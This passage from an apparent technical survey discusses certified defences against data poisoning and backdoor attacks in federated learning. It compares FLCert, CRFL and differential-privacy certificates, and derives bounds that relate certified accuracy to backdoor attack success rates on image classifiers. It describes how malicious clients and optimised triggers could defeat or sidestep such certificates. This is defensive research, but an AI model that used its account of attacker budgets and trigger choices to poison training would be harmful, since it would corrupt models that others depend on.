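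FLCert's proof doesn't use the aggregation rule inside each group, so certified accuracy doesn't reflect any attacks that a robust rule stops there. The rule affects certified accuracy only through how well the groups' models perform without an attack. With 200 groups, Krum gave lower certified accuracy than FedAvg because each group's model was less accurate. The certificate measures the protection that voting provides, so it doesn't show whether Krum itself is robust.

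Training the models need not take more communication per client than training a single model, because they converge faster on small groups. With communication per client held equal, FLCert-D still reached 73% certified accuracy against 100 malicious clients on non-IID data. But the operator has to store 500 models and run all of them for every prediction.

### Changes to the test input

CRFL and FLCert both certify the prediction for a particular input. To apply FLCert to backdoors, Cao and colleagues add the trigger to the test images and certify the labels that the ensemble gives them. This works for a small fixed patch, which doesn't affect a clean model's predictions, and they found similar certified accuracy with and without the trigger. But an optimised trigger can make even a clean model misclassify an image. The certificate would then prove only that poisoning cannot change the wrong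 prediction, which doesn't help the operator.

A full backdoor certificate must cover changes to the training data and the test input together. *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026) calls a prediction $(R, \rho)$-robust if it stays the same whenever the training data change by at most $R$ and the test input by at most $\rho$. The method adds randomness to training and prediction, uses tools from differential privacy to limit how much each stage can reveal about a change, and combines the two limits into one certificate. The experiments cover MNIST and CIFAR-10.

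Rose and Oprea pursue the same goal by training on random subsets of the data and adding noise to features, labels and test inputs. They describe the whole region of budgets within which a prediction is safe, which is more informative than a single radius because tolerating a larger trigger may mean tolerating fewer poisoned examples.

Both methods are for centralised training, and they don't transfer directly to federated learning. Rose and Oprea limit the number of poisoned examples, but a malicious client can poison all of its data and send an update that no honest training would produce. A federated version would have to limit the influence of whole clients, as FLCert does, and allow for changes to the test input.

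### The gap between the bounds

Certified accuracy translates into an upper bound on ASR. If a triggered input has a correct label that no attack within the budget can change, it can never receive the wrong target label. Let $\mathrm{ASR}^*$ be the highest ASR that any attack with at most $m$ malicious clients could reach with a given trigger, and let $\mathrm{CA}(m)$ be the certified accuracy on triggered test inputs. If the target class makes up a share $\pi$ of the test set, then

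$$\max_{a \,\in\, \text{suite}} \mathrm{ASR}(a) \;\leq\; \mathrm{ASR}^* \;\leq\; \frac{1-\mathrm{CA}(m)}{1-\pi}$$

provided that every attack in the suite uses the same trigger and stays within the same budget. The division by $1-\pi$ is needed because ASR leaves out the target class, while the certified accuracy here includes it.

For FLCert-D on IID MNIST with 100 malicious clients, a certified accuracy of 81% gives an upper bound of about 21% on attack success rate (ASR). Cao and colleagues show measured ASRs only in a chart, so suppose for illustration that the strongest attack tested reached 1%. The true worst case would then lie between 1% and 21%. The range is much wider for a defence without a certificate. FedSurrogate's worst measured ASR on CIFAR-10 was 2.06%, but its upper bound is 100% because nothing has been proved about it.

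Part of FLCert's gap arises because its proof allows the attacker to turn every vote they control towards the runner-up. A backdoor has one fixed target label, which is often not the runner-up. Suppose the ensemble gives 300 votes to the digit 7, 150 to 1 and 50 to 0, and the target is 0. With 100 malicious clients, the image counts as uncertified because they could make 1 win, but they would have to change at least 125 votes to make 0 win. An evaluator who knows the target can count the votes this way and obtain a tighter upper bound, but it holds only for that target.

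Stronger adaptive attacks can also narrow the gap by raising the lower bound. With the current bounds, an operator who can tolerate an ASR of 25% could rely on the certificate for this trigger and number of attackers, but one with a limit of 5% could not tell whether FLCert meets it.
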